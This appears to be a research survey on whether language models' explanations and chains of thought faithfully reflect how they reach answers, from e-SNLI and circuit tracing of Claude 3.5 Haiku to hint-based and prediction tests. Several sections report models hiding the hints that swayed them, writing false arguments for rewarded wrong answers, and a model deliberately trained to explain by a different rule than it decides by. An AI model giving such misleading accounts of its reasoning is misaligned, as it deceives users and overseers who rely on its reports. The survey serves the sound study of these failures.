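Later systems started from pretrained language models and generated better explanations, but some of these still contradicted each other. In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) improved the search for contradictions by also swapping in antonyms and unrelated nouns. They tested WT5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters that other researchers had trained to explain its answers. The original search took 10 days and found contradictions for 2.2% of the e-SNLI test pairs, while the new one took 40 minutes and found them for 12.9%. For example, the model generated one explanation in which a dirt bike is a motorbike and another in which it is not.

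More convincing explanations were not always more consistent. On a set of common-sense questions, people rated WT5-base's explanations higher than those of an older system (0.55 against 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the search found contradictions on about twice as many test questions for WT5-base. Jang and colleagues reduced the contradictions by adding relevant facts to the input, such as that a dirt bike is a motorcycle. Adding a fact can correct an error about dirt bikes, but it doesn't make the explanation a more accurate description of how the model produces its answer.

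### Inserting words and rebuilding inputs

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) presents two tests that compare an explanation with the model's answers, and applies them to four systems built from T5-base, a pretrained language model. The systems differed in whether they used one network or two to produce the answer and the explanation, and in whether they used the answer to generate the explanation.

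The word-insertion test looks for a few words that change the answer when added to the input. The new explanation fails if it mentions none of them. Atanasova and colleagues trained an editing network to suggest insertions that would change the answer, and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. With each method, they tried four candidates at each of four positions.

One premise described a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony. The hypothesis was "A tall person in a suit", and the model answered "neutral", explaining that not all men are tall. After the editor changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model answered "contradiction". That answer is sensible because the suit is black, but the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which is false and doesn't mention the color.

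The input-rebuilding test checks whether the stated reason is enough to produce the answer. Most e-SNLI explanations follow a few patterns, such as "just because X does not mean Y", so a program can extract X and Y and give them to the model as a new premise and hypothesis. If the explanation stated the real reason, the model should give the same answer.

In one example, the premise was that people were standing outside a building and talking, and the hypothesis was that they were having a chat before going into the work building. The model answered "neutral" and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. The program turned this explanation into the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat". The model answered "entailment", so the stated reason did not lead to "neutral" on its own. The real reason may have been that going to work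 was not part of the original premise, but the test cannot confirm this.

The table shows the range across the four systems on e-SNLI and two commonsense datasets, CoS-E and ComVE. CoS-E has multiple-choice questions, and the task in ComVE is to pick which of two sentences makes no sense.

| Result | e-SNLI | CoS-E | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases where an insertion changed the answer | 61–67% | 57–67% | 58–63% |
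| Of these, cases where an explanation left out the inserted words | 49–58% | 82–88% | 74–84% |
| Word-insertion failures, as a share of all test cases | 31–37% | 49–59% | 43–52% |
| Input-rebuilding failures, as a share of all test cases | 8–10% | no test | 23–40% |

The study's text puts the failure rate on the input-rebuilding test for e-SNLI at up to 14%, but its table shows at most 9.7%. This rate is low partly because the program could rebuild only 39% to 45% of the inputs. About a fifth of those it rebuilt led to a different answer. None of the four designs was consistently more faithful than the others. In 2018, Camburu and colleagues had hoped that a model would have better reasons for its labels if it wrote the explanation first, but these results gave that little support.

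These percentages do not measure how often explanations are unfaithful overall. Trying more insertions would find more failures, and an explanation that passes may still be unfaithful. Atanasova and colleagues also acknowledged that an inserted word may change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the input. An explanation that mentions that part but not the inserted word would then fail the test, although it is only incomplete. Rebuilt inputs are often much shorter than the originals, and the model may handle them differently because of their length.

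The word-insertion test is also easy to game, because an explanation that repeats the whole input will always contain the inserted word. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) pointed this out and proposed measuring whether explanations mention a word more often when it has a larger effect on the answer. The researchers tried this on Llama 2, a family of general language models, after showing it 20 examples with human explanations. The largest model left out answer-changing words in only 24% of cases on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, compared with 29% on e-SNLI. But the correlation between a word's effect and whether it was mentioned was only 0.08 on ECQA, compared with 0.41 on e-SNLI. The ECQA explanations did well on the original test because they repeated much of the question.

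### What general language models inherited

Few people would now build a network just to explain entailment labels, since a general language model can explain its answer to almost any question. But these models also learn from reasons written by people. According to *The CoT Collection* (2023), researchers who trained language models to write out reasons mostly relied on nine public datasets, including e-SNLI.

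The loss carried over as well. When a language model trains on a question followed by the correct answer and a human explanation, it learns to make each of those words likely. The loss for the answer and the explanation is then

$$-\log p(y^* \mid x) \;-\; \sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1},\, y^*,\, x)$$

which is the e-SNLI loss without the weights. One network now produces both the answer and the explanation, so the explanation could draw on the computation behind the answer. The loss still doesn't reward it for doing so.

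In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argued that a model may use different parameters for its answers and its explanations. In their view, tests that only change inputs and compare outputs measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Consistency with the model's answers is necessary for an explanation to be faithful, but doesn't guarantee it. *Cross-Examiner* (2025), which uses follow-up questions to look for inconsistencies, accepts this limit but still treats consistency as worth testing. That seems right, because a user who finds a contradiction knows that at least one of the answers or explanations is unreliable, even without knowing which.

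*Pando* (2026) deliberately trained some models to decide by one rule and explain their answers by another that used entirely different information. For example, a model might decide based on whether logging is on, but explain its "yes" by saying that access to a tool is enabled. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce this mismatch, but it doesn't rule it out.

A model trained to imitate human explanations may still give true ones if it comes to reason as people do. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models gave explanations that better predicted the models' own answers and agreed more with human reasons. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) also found that larger models' explanations were more faithful, but warned that copying human explanations may reveal little if models and people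 solve a task differently.

Researchers can avoid relying on human reasons by building the training examples from the model's behavior. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method for identifying a word that influenced the model's prediction and writing an explanation based on it. The researchers called these examples "pseudo-faithful" because nobody has truly faithful ones to train on.

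Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, put the model's behavior into the loss itself:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(e, y)\big]$$

Here $e$ is the model's description of how it handles a kind of request, $y$ is its actual response to one such request, and $\phi$ scores how well the description fits the response. The loss is minus the average score. In one experiment, a model first learned to simulate flips of named coins with different biases. For coins whose bias it had never seen in writing, the model could produce heads at about the right rate but could not reliably state that rate. Training on the new loss made its statements much more accurate, even for coins left out of that training. In another experiment, the model described which requests it would refuse. A second model that read these descriptions predicted the refusals with 36% accuracy before the training and 92% after.

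Unlike the e-SNLI loss, this loss penalizes a description that doesn't match what the model does. But $\phi$ takes only the description and the response as input, not the computation that produced the response.

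## A language model explains how it added 36 and 59

To check whether a model's explanation of its answer matches the computation that produced it, researchers need a separate account of that computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) produced one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They traced how Haiku got 95 from 36 + 59 and also asked it how it had done the sum. Haiku said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens, but the trace showed a different method.

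### How to trace a computation

The researchers call such a trace an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make one. Haiku's neurons are hard to read because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a more readable network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for part of the model. In each layer of the model, attention moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and a second component processes the information at each token. The transcoder replaces only the second component. It has 30 million units, called features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

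Training the transcoder minimized this loss:

$$\sum_{\ell}\lVert \hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_i^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $y^{\ell}$ is the output of the original component at layer $\ell$, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's imitation of it, so the first sum penalizes inaccurate imitation. In the second sum, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the activity of feature $i$, $\lVert W_i^{\ell}\rVert$ is the size of its effect, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. This sum penalizes using many features at once. When few features are active, each one is more likely to stand for something recognizable, such as Texas, although the loss doesn't reward that directly.

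With a trained transcoder, the researchers make a graph for one prompt in five steps:

1. Run the prompt with the transcoder's features in place of the original components. Copy the attention patterns from the original model, and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output is off. For this prompt, the result now matches the original model exactly.
2. Calculate the links. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier ones. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $a_s w_{s\to t}$, the activity of $s$ times the strength of the connection.
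3. Remove the features and links that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the explained behavior.
4. Label each remaining feature by reading the texts that activate it, and group features that play similar roles.
5. Change some of these features in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues first illustrated the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". Alongside this two-step route, the graph also has a direct link from Dallas to "Austin".

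They then intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that stood for California. When they swapped these in for the Texas features on the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This tested the graph, because if Haiku had only memorized that Dallas goes with Austin, the swap would not have changed its answer.

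### Two paths to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One works with rough sizes, where features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other works with last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for a sum that ends in 5. Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95. (Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of medium precision.)

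The 6-plus-9 feature works like an entry in a memorized addition table, and Haiku also uses it outside arithmetic. For example, it was active when Haiku predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the 6-plus-9 feature with a 9-plus-9 feature, Haiku predicted 1998.

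Interventions on the original sum supported the two-path account. Suppressing the final 6 of 36 shut down the last-digit path but left the feature for a sum near 92 mostly active, and Haiku answered 98. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path. The exact digits were harder to predict. Haiku might have answered 98 because it added 9 to itself. But then suppressing the final 9 of 59 should have made it add 6 to itself and answer 92, and it answered 91.

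In the method Haiku described, the tens digit depends on the ones, because 3 + 5 makes 9 only with the carried 1. In the graph, Haiku's estimate of the sum's rough size doesn't depend on the last digits. So the explanation was right that 6 and 9 determine the last digit, but wrong about where the 9 in 95 came from. Changing the question would not have revealed this error, because both methods give the correct answer to any sum.

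### Why Haiku described carrying

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, which is plausible, but they did not test it. In their account, Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating people's descriptions, in its training text, of the method they learned at school. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights toward whatever computation gave the right digits. As with the e-SNLI models, nothing in training compared the explanation with the computation.

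People also misreport the causes of their own behavior. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often use a plausible theory to explain what they did, because they cannot observe the actual cause. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites this work as a reason for caution about what language models report about themselves.

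The parallel is weaker for addition. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by carrying does the steps deliberately, one at a time, and can usually report them accurately. Haiku gave the same kind of report without having done the steps. The evidence also differs, because Nisbett and Wilson had to infer the real causes from people's behavior, whereas researchers can record and change every number inside a model, even if they can't yet interpret most of them.

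### How strong the evidence is

The graph describes the transcoder's computation, which only approximates Haiku's. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of about 22%. The corrections added in the first step make up for this error, but nobody can interpret them, so they could contain an undetected carrying step. The interventions make it unlikely that Haiku relies mainly on carrying, but they don't rule out a small contribution from carrying.

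*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses what an intervention such as the Dallas swap can prove. The features belong to the transcoder, but the original model produces the answer "Sacramento", so the transcoder's predictions would tend to fail if it misrepresented the original. The test is therefore partly independent of the transcoder, though the researchers still used its features to choose what to change.

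The labels may also be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues labeled addition features from examples of text, they made many mistakes, such as mistaking a 6-plus-9 feature for one that means "the sum ends in 5". They could correct these by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and charting when each feature was active. Researchers can't test every possible input for a concept like Texas, so the labels in the addition graph are probably more reliable than most.

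The method also gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. The graph takes attention patterns as given, so it can leave out the important step. When Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, as the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B beside that option but did not show how Haiku had identified 1945 as correct.

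Ameisen and colleagues cite other researchers who used different methods and also found that language models add by combining several rules of thumb. The evidence for this mechanism is therefore fairly strong. However, the comparison with Haiku's explanation comes from one question to one model, so it doesn't show how often self-explanations are wrong in this way.

### Asking models about planted concepts

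When Haiku wrote its explanation, it could still use attention to draw on activations from computing the sum. It might therefore have had privileged access, meaning information about its own computation that is unavailable to an outsider who sees only inputs and outputs. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models can report on their internal states by planting something in those states for them to report.

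Lindsey represented a concept such as dust by recording a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracting its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, added the result to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. To succeed, the model had to name the concept and report the injection before writing that name, since otherwise it could have inferred the answer from its own text.

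At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. The commercial models Lindsey tested gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one failure, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm, although "ocean" was the injected concept. Successful answers often included details nobody could verify, such as a claim that the thought felt like a gentle intrusion.

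Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model to explain an answer. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When he asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its account of its output therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, and Lindsey could make the account false by changing that state.

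In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large models whose weights are public, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected 821 concepts into the models. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of the trials with coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 14%. About 75% of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the models detect something unusual and then make up what it is, which they compare with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. Injections also led to some plainly false reports. At one setting, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

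*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a similar split in Gemma 3 27B, where detecting that a concept was injected and naming it rely on largely separate mechanisms. The model learned to detect injections in later training. Before that, it reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not one had occurred. When the researchers removed the internal direction that makes the trained model refuse requests, detection rose from 11% to 64% and false alarms from 0% to 7%. They suggest that training models to deny having thoughts hides some of this ability.

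Singh and colleagues question what the models detect. In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations were changed" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They therefore added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they often reported an injection in these trials too. Adding "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer did not help these two models distinguish manipulated text from changed activations. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection in any condition, so it did not reproduce the result.

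Results also vary with the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that background information about introspection lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 75% to 38% but raised the accuracy of a Qwen model.

The dispute is partly about definitions. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts detecting an unusual internal change as introspective access if the model's report depends on the change through an internal route and does more than put the change directly into words. Even by that definition, the experiments test whether a model can report a planted concept, which is much easier than explaining how it reached an answer.

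### Training models to report their computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on questions about computations. If $q$ is a question about a target model $\mathcal M$, and $T(\mathcal M, q)$ is the answer that researchers get by examining or running that model, the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p\big(T(\mathcal M, q)\mid q\big)\big]$$

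This loss rewards text that matches measurements of the target model. The explainer, the model that learns to answer, starts as either a copy of the target or a different model.

In the first of three tasks, the explainer received a feature from inside the target and described what kind of text activates it. The second was much like the Dallas swap. The researchers ran the target on "Paris is the capital of", inserted an activation from "Rome is the capital of", and had the explainer predict whether the answer would change and to what. In the third, a multiple-choice question came with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer predicted what the target would answer without it.

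| Task | Target model | Trained copy of the target | Different trained model | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a feature (score out of 100) | Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 70 (Qwen3 8B) | 40 |
| Predict the result of a swap (exact match) | Qwen3 8B | 64% | 54% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5% |
| Predict the effect of removing a hint (exact match) | Qwen3 8B | 83% | 58% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 9% |

Training made a large difference. Without it, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, but the answer actually changed in about half. The trained copies also did better than the different models, which Li and colleagues interpret as evidence of privileged access.

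Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the target model, Llama 3.1 8B, described the target's features just as well as the copy did, with a score of 77. Llama 3.1 70B is much larger but scored at most 74. The advantage seems to depend on how closely the explainer's activations resemble the target's. In the first two tasks, every explainer received the relevant activation, so the copy had no extra information about it and was just better at interpreting it.

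The hint task is closer to privileged access in the usual sense, because the explainer saw only text. But a copy of Qwen might do well by answering the question without the hint, rather than by examining how Qwen used the hint. The researchers also kept the target fixed while training the explainer, so even the trained copy describes an earlier version of itself.

Later tests of privileged access have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how their own answers would change in altered situations, and also trained each model on the other's data. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cites another negative result, which concerns the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Models guessed their own setting no better than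 they guessed other models' settings.

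## Testing the reasons that language models give

Checking Haiku's account of one sum took a specially trained transcoder. Most tests of self-explanations and chains of thought are easier to run because researchers only change the prompt and compare the model's new answer with the reasons it gave. The results of these tests seem to conflict. When researchers plant a hint that changes a model's answer, the model usually doesn't mention the hint in its reasons. But readers usually predict a model's answers to similar questions better when they have seen its reasons.

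### Planting a hint in the prompt

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test in 2023. They added a cue that favored one answer to a question. If the model switched to that answer and its explanation did not mention the cue, they counted the explanation as unfaithful. Typical cues in such studies are an opinion ("A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A") or a series of solved examples in which the right answer always has the same letter. The test detected many unfaithful explanations, according to Mayne, Kang and colleagues, and became the basis for later studies. Hase and Potts (2026) write in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that in these explanations the models interpreted the evidence selectively to reach conclusions that seemed settled in advance.

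Planting a hint in the prompt lets the tester know one real cause of the answer without looking inside the model. The prompts with and without the hint are otherwise identical, so if the answer changes, the hint caused the change.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) applies the test to models that write long chains of thought. The researchers gave two models hints about how to answer test questions. In the cases where a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (*IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas*, 2026).

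In another experiment, Anthropic researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer instead of saying that they had used the hint. This is worse than just leaving out the hint, because it would mislead a reader about the subject as well as about the model.

### Leaving out a cause or inventing one

The usual scoring of hint tests does not distinguish incomplete explanations from made-up ones. A chain of thought that omits the hint fails even if the other reasons it gives are the model's real ones. Zaman and Srivastava argue that many of the chains of thought that fail are only incomplete.

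They first reproduced the usual result with three small open models (two from the Llama family and Gemma 3 4B) and three sets of questions. The hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer given in the prompt's metadata, and black squares that marked the right option in four solved examples and the suggested option in the question. For every combination of model, question set and hint, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint when it had changed the answer. With the metadata and black squares, nearly all of them left it out.

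They then gave the failed texts two other tests. One replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots, and the text passes if the answer changes, because that shows the text was contributing to the answer. The other retrains the model to forget one step of the reasoning at a time, and the text passes if forgetting at least one of the steps changes the answer the model gives without a chain of thought. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the texts that this test could assess passed it, with every hint and set of questions. The pass rate on the three-dots test was above 20% in many settings, and reached 60% for the same model with black squares and 72% for a larger model.

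In some models, more than half of the explanations that hint tests flag as unfaithful pass another measure. But the other measures are lenient. Replacing a text with dots shows whether the model needed the text, and the model could need it even if the text misdescribes how the model used it. The forgetting test requires only one influential step, so a chain of thought with one real reason and five invented ones would pass.

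Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models would mention the hint if they had more attempts. They generated 128 chains of thought for each question. Let $n$ be the number that ended in the hinted answer and $c$ the number of those that mentioned the hint. The measure, faithful@k, estimates the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts mentions it:

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

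The fraction is the chance that all $k$ attempts come from the $n-c$ that don't mention the hint. If 32 attempts end in the hinted answer and 4 of them mention the hint, faithful@1 is 4/32, or 0.125, and faithful@16 is about 0.95.

When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 at 16 attempts, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was metadata or black squares, extra attempts made little difference for these small models. Zaman and Srivastava argue that if a model leaves out a hint because it is compressing its reasoning, some attempts will include it, but if its explanations are truly unfaithful, more attempts will not help. They interpret the rise for the professor's opinion as a sign that the explanations were incomplete.

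This argument is weaker than their retests. The formula cannot fall as $k$ grows, and it rises whenever some attempts mention the hint and others do not. A rising curve therefore shows only that the model sometimes mentions the hint. The score can reach 0.95 even when seven out of eight explanations omit the hint, as in the example, and a user normally reads one explanation rather than 16. The flat curves for metadata and black squares also fit a simpler account, that models sometimes mention a professor's opinion and almost never mention formatting.

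The scoring was also unreliable. A language model judged whether each text mentioned the hint, and Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that only 36% of the mentions it reported were real and that it found only 31% of the real mentions. They repeated the dots and forgetting tests on texts that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held. They do not describe a similar check for faithful@k, where one false detection in 16 attempts is enough for a pass.

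The researchers' best evidence comes from separating two ways a hint can affect a model's answer. The hint can act directly, or it can change the chain of thought, which then changes the answer. Suppose a model gives option B a probability of 0.10 when it reads the original question and its original chain of thought. If the researchers add a hint for B to the question but keep the original chain of thought, and the probability rises to 0.25, the direct effect is 0.15. If they keep the original question but use the chain of thought that the model wrote after seeing the hint, and the probability rises to 0.40, the indirect effect is 0.30.

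When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though none of these texts mentioned the professor. The hint therefore changed the answer partly through the text. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect when the hint was metadata, while the indirect effect was usually larger when the hint was black squares.

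These results let us judge explanations more precisely than the hint test does. If a hint changes the answer mainly through the written reasoning, the stated reasons did affect the answer, but the explanation is incomplete because it omits why the reasoning leaned that way. If the hint mainly affects the answer directly, the written reasons had little to do with the change, and "unfaithful" is the better word. In both cases, a reader checking the explanation for improper influences will miss the hint.

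Hint tests also work only on models whose answers hints can change. Mayne and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore hints reliably, and that Anthropic dropped the measure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some open models are still easier to influence. Hase and Potts found that one set of hints changed 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

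In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues proposed a prediction test that does not depend on hints. A second language model, called the predictor, predicts the first model's answer to a similar question, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. If the original question describes a patient who may have heart disease, for example, the similar one describes another patient who differs in at most two features.

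The result of the test depends heavily on the choice of similar question. Automatic edits can produce patients who make no medical sense, so Mayne and colleagues took most of their questions from real records. A question that is too different tests something other than the explanation. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation compares their weights. Predicting whether it would also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill mostly requires knowing what weight it would give for a dollar bill.

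Let $A_0$ be the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it. The score, called normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

If a predictor gets 70 of 100 answers right without explanations and 79 with them, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 30%. An improvement from 90 to 93 gives the same score, because the explanations again removed 30% of the predictor's errors. The score is zero if explanations don't help, and negative if they mislead the predictor more often than they help it.

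The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions drawn equally from seven datasets. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees who quit, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Averaged over five predictors, explanations helped for every model, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. Raw accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. NSG also varied widely by subject, from 6.0% for the moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

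No explanation could have reached 100%, because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers estimated the best possible score for two models by asking them the questions repeatedly. Gemma 3 27B scored 34.9% out of a possible 91.0%, and Qwen3 32B scored 35.6% out of a possible 77.8%. Inconsistency therefore accounts for only part of the shortfall. The rest could come from poor explanations or from predictors that made poor use of them.

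An explanation might also help a predictor without containing information about the particular model. A predictor can use a sensible remark about heart disease to infer what a sensible model would probably do. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Across the five families, the average NSG ranged from 30% to 36% with the models' own explanations and from 28% to 33% with the replacements. The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the replacements came from stronger models.

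The researchers take this as evidence of privileged access. The effect is consistent but small. The replacements provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so an outsider could supply most of an explanation's predictive value. Models that reason before answering could also draw on their earlier reasoning text when they explained themselves. The Gemma 3 models, which do not reason first, had the smallest advantage. Mayne and colleagues add that a model may have learned about its own habits during training, which would help it explain itself without any access to how it computed a given answer.

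Some explanations made the predictions worse. The researchers called an explanation egregiously unfaithful if it led all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model, and in 6% to 9% for most of the larger ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between a car going straight and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It chose to go straight, and explained that when the numbers are equal it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The women survived in both versions, but the explanation did not mention gender. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

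Unlike that case, most of the misleading explanations did not look like hidden social bias. In the income data, they were more common when the similar question changed a person's education or occupation, but no more common when it changed sex, race or age. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) did find explanations that hid the influence of social bias, but its social bias task was designed to bring out such effects, so the two findings do not contradict each other. The study had a language model edit individual concepts in a question, estimated how much each concept affected the answer, and compared this with the concepts that the explanation implied were important. On medical questions, it also found explanations that made false claims about which evidence had influenced the answer.

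### Comparing the explanation with the model's internal state

Hint tests and prediction tests use only the model's inputs and outputs, so neither would have caught Haiku's incorrect explanation that it carried the 1. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) instead compares explanations with the model's activations.

The main example for the NeuroFaith method is the question of which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. A model can answer "Sweden" by first identifying the director, Ingmar Bergman, and then his country. If it explains its answer this way, NeuroFaith extracts the intermediate step, "Ingmar Bergman", from the explanation. It then uses another method to turn activations into text, choosing the activations where earlier work had found that models resolve such steps. The explanation passes if Bergman appears in the text from at least one of them.

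For an explanation that names $p$ concepts, the score is the share that pass:

$$F = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathbf{1}[\text{concept } i \text{ passes}]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the concept passes and 0 if it does not. A question like the one about *Persona* has only one intermediate step, so its score is either 0 or 1.

The researchers tested three sizes of Gemma 2 and a Mistral model on such questions. When the answer was right, the step named in the explanation appeared in the activations in 48% of cases for the smallest Gemma model and 69% for the largest. The test can also distinguish a model that used the right fact from one that only knew it. When the largest Gemma model answered correctly, its explanations named the right intermediate step 78% of the time, but that step appeared in its activations only 65% of the time. In some of the other cases, the model may have gone straight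 from the film to the country and worked out the director only when explaining its answer.

An explanation can fail this test and still be right, because the method that turns activations into text can miss things. It can also pass and be wrong, because information can be present in an activation without affecting the output, like the oddness of $a$ in the toy network. Bhan and colleagues recognize this, and for other tasks they propose manipulating a concept in the activations to see whether the answer changes.

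In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) propose a measure called Causal Faithfulness. It uses activation patching, an intervention in which researchers replace activations from one run of a model with those from another and record the effect. They do this for both the answer and the explanation to check whether the same internal states matter to each. In models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, they found that explanations were more faithful after alignment tuning, the later training that makes a model more helpful and better behaved.

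This measure can detect an explanation that comes from a separate process from the one that produced the answer. But Bhan and colleagues point out that such methods show which parts of a network contributed, not what those parts represent. An explanation could draw on the same activations as the answer and still describe them wrongly.

### When the stated reasons are not enough

Another approach adapts the sufficiency test for feature scores to text explanations, where a tester can't delete everything except the stated reasons. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) has the model generate other inputs that fit its explanation. The paper's measure, SCSuff, uses these inputs to score whether the explanation contains enough information to account for the output.

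They found that explanations were generally insufficient, and that larger or more accurate models did only slightly better, if at all. This is compatible with the positive results on prediction. An explanation that removes a third of a predictor's errors is useful, but the remaining errors show that it omits some of what determines the answer.

Nguyen and colleagues also proved that whether an explanation is sufficient can depend on which other inputs the tester considers. An invented example shows how, and why tests of the same explanation can disagree. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease only if the patient is over 55, the patient has chest pain, and the user suggests heart disease. The user suggests heart disease for a 62-year-old patient with chest pain. The model diagnoses heart disease and explains that the patient is over 55 and has chest pain.

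| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Fail | Without the suggestion the answer is no, and the explanation omits it |
| Predicting answers about other patients, with the suggestion kept | Pass | The answer is yes exactly when the patient is over 55 and has chest pain |
| Checking whether each stated reason has an effect | Pass | Removing either reason changes the answer to no |
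| Sufficiency, if every other input includes the suggestion | Pass | Every patient who fits the explanation gets a yes |
| Sufficiency, if only half of the other inputs include it | Fail | Only half of the patients who fit the explanation get a yes |

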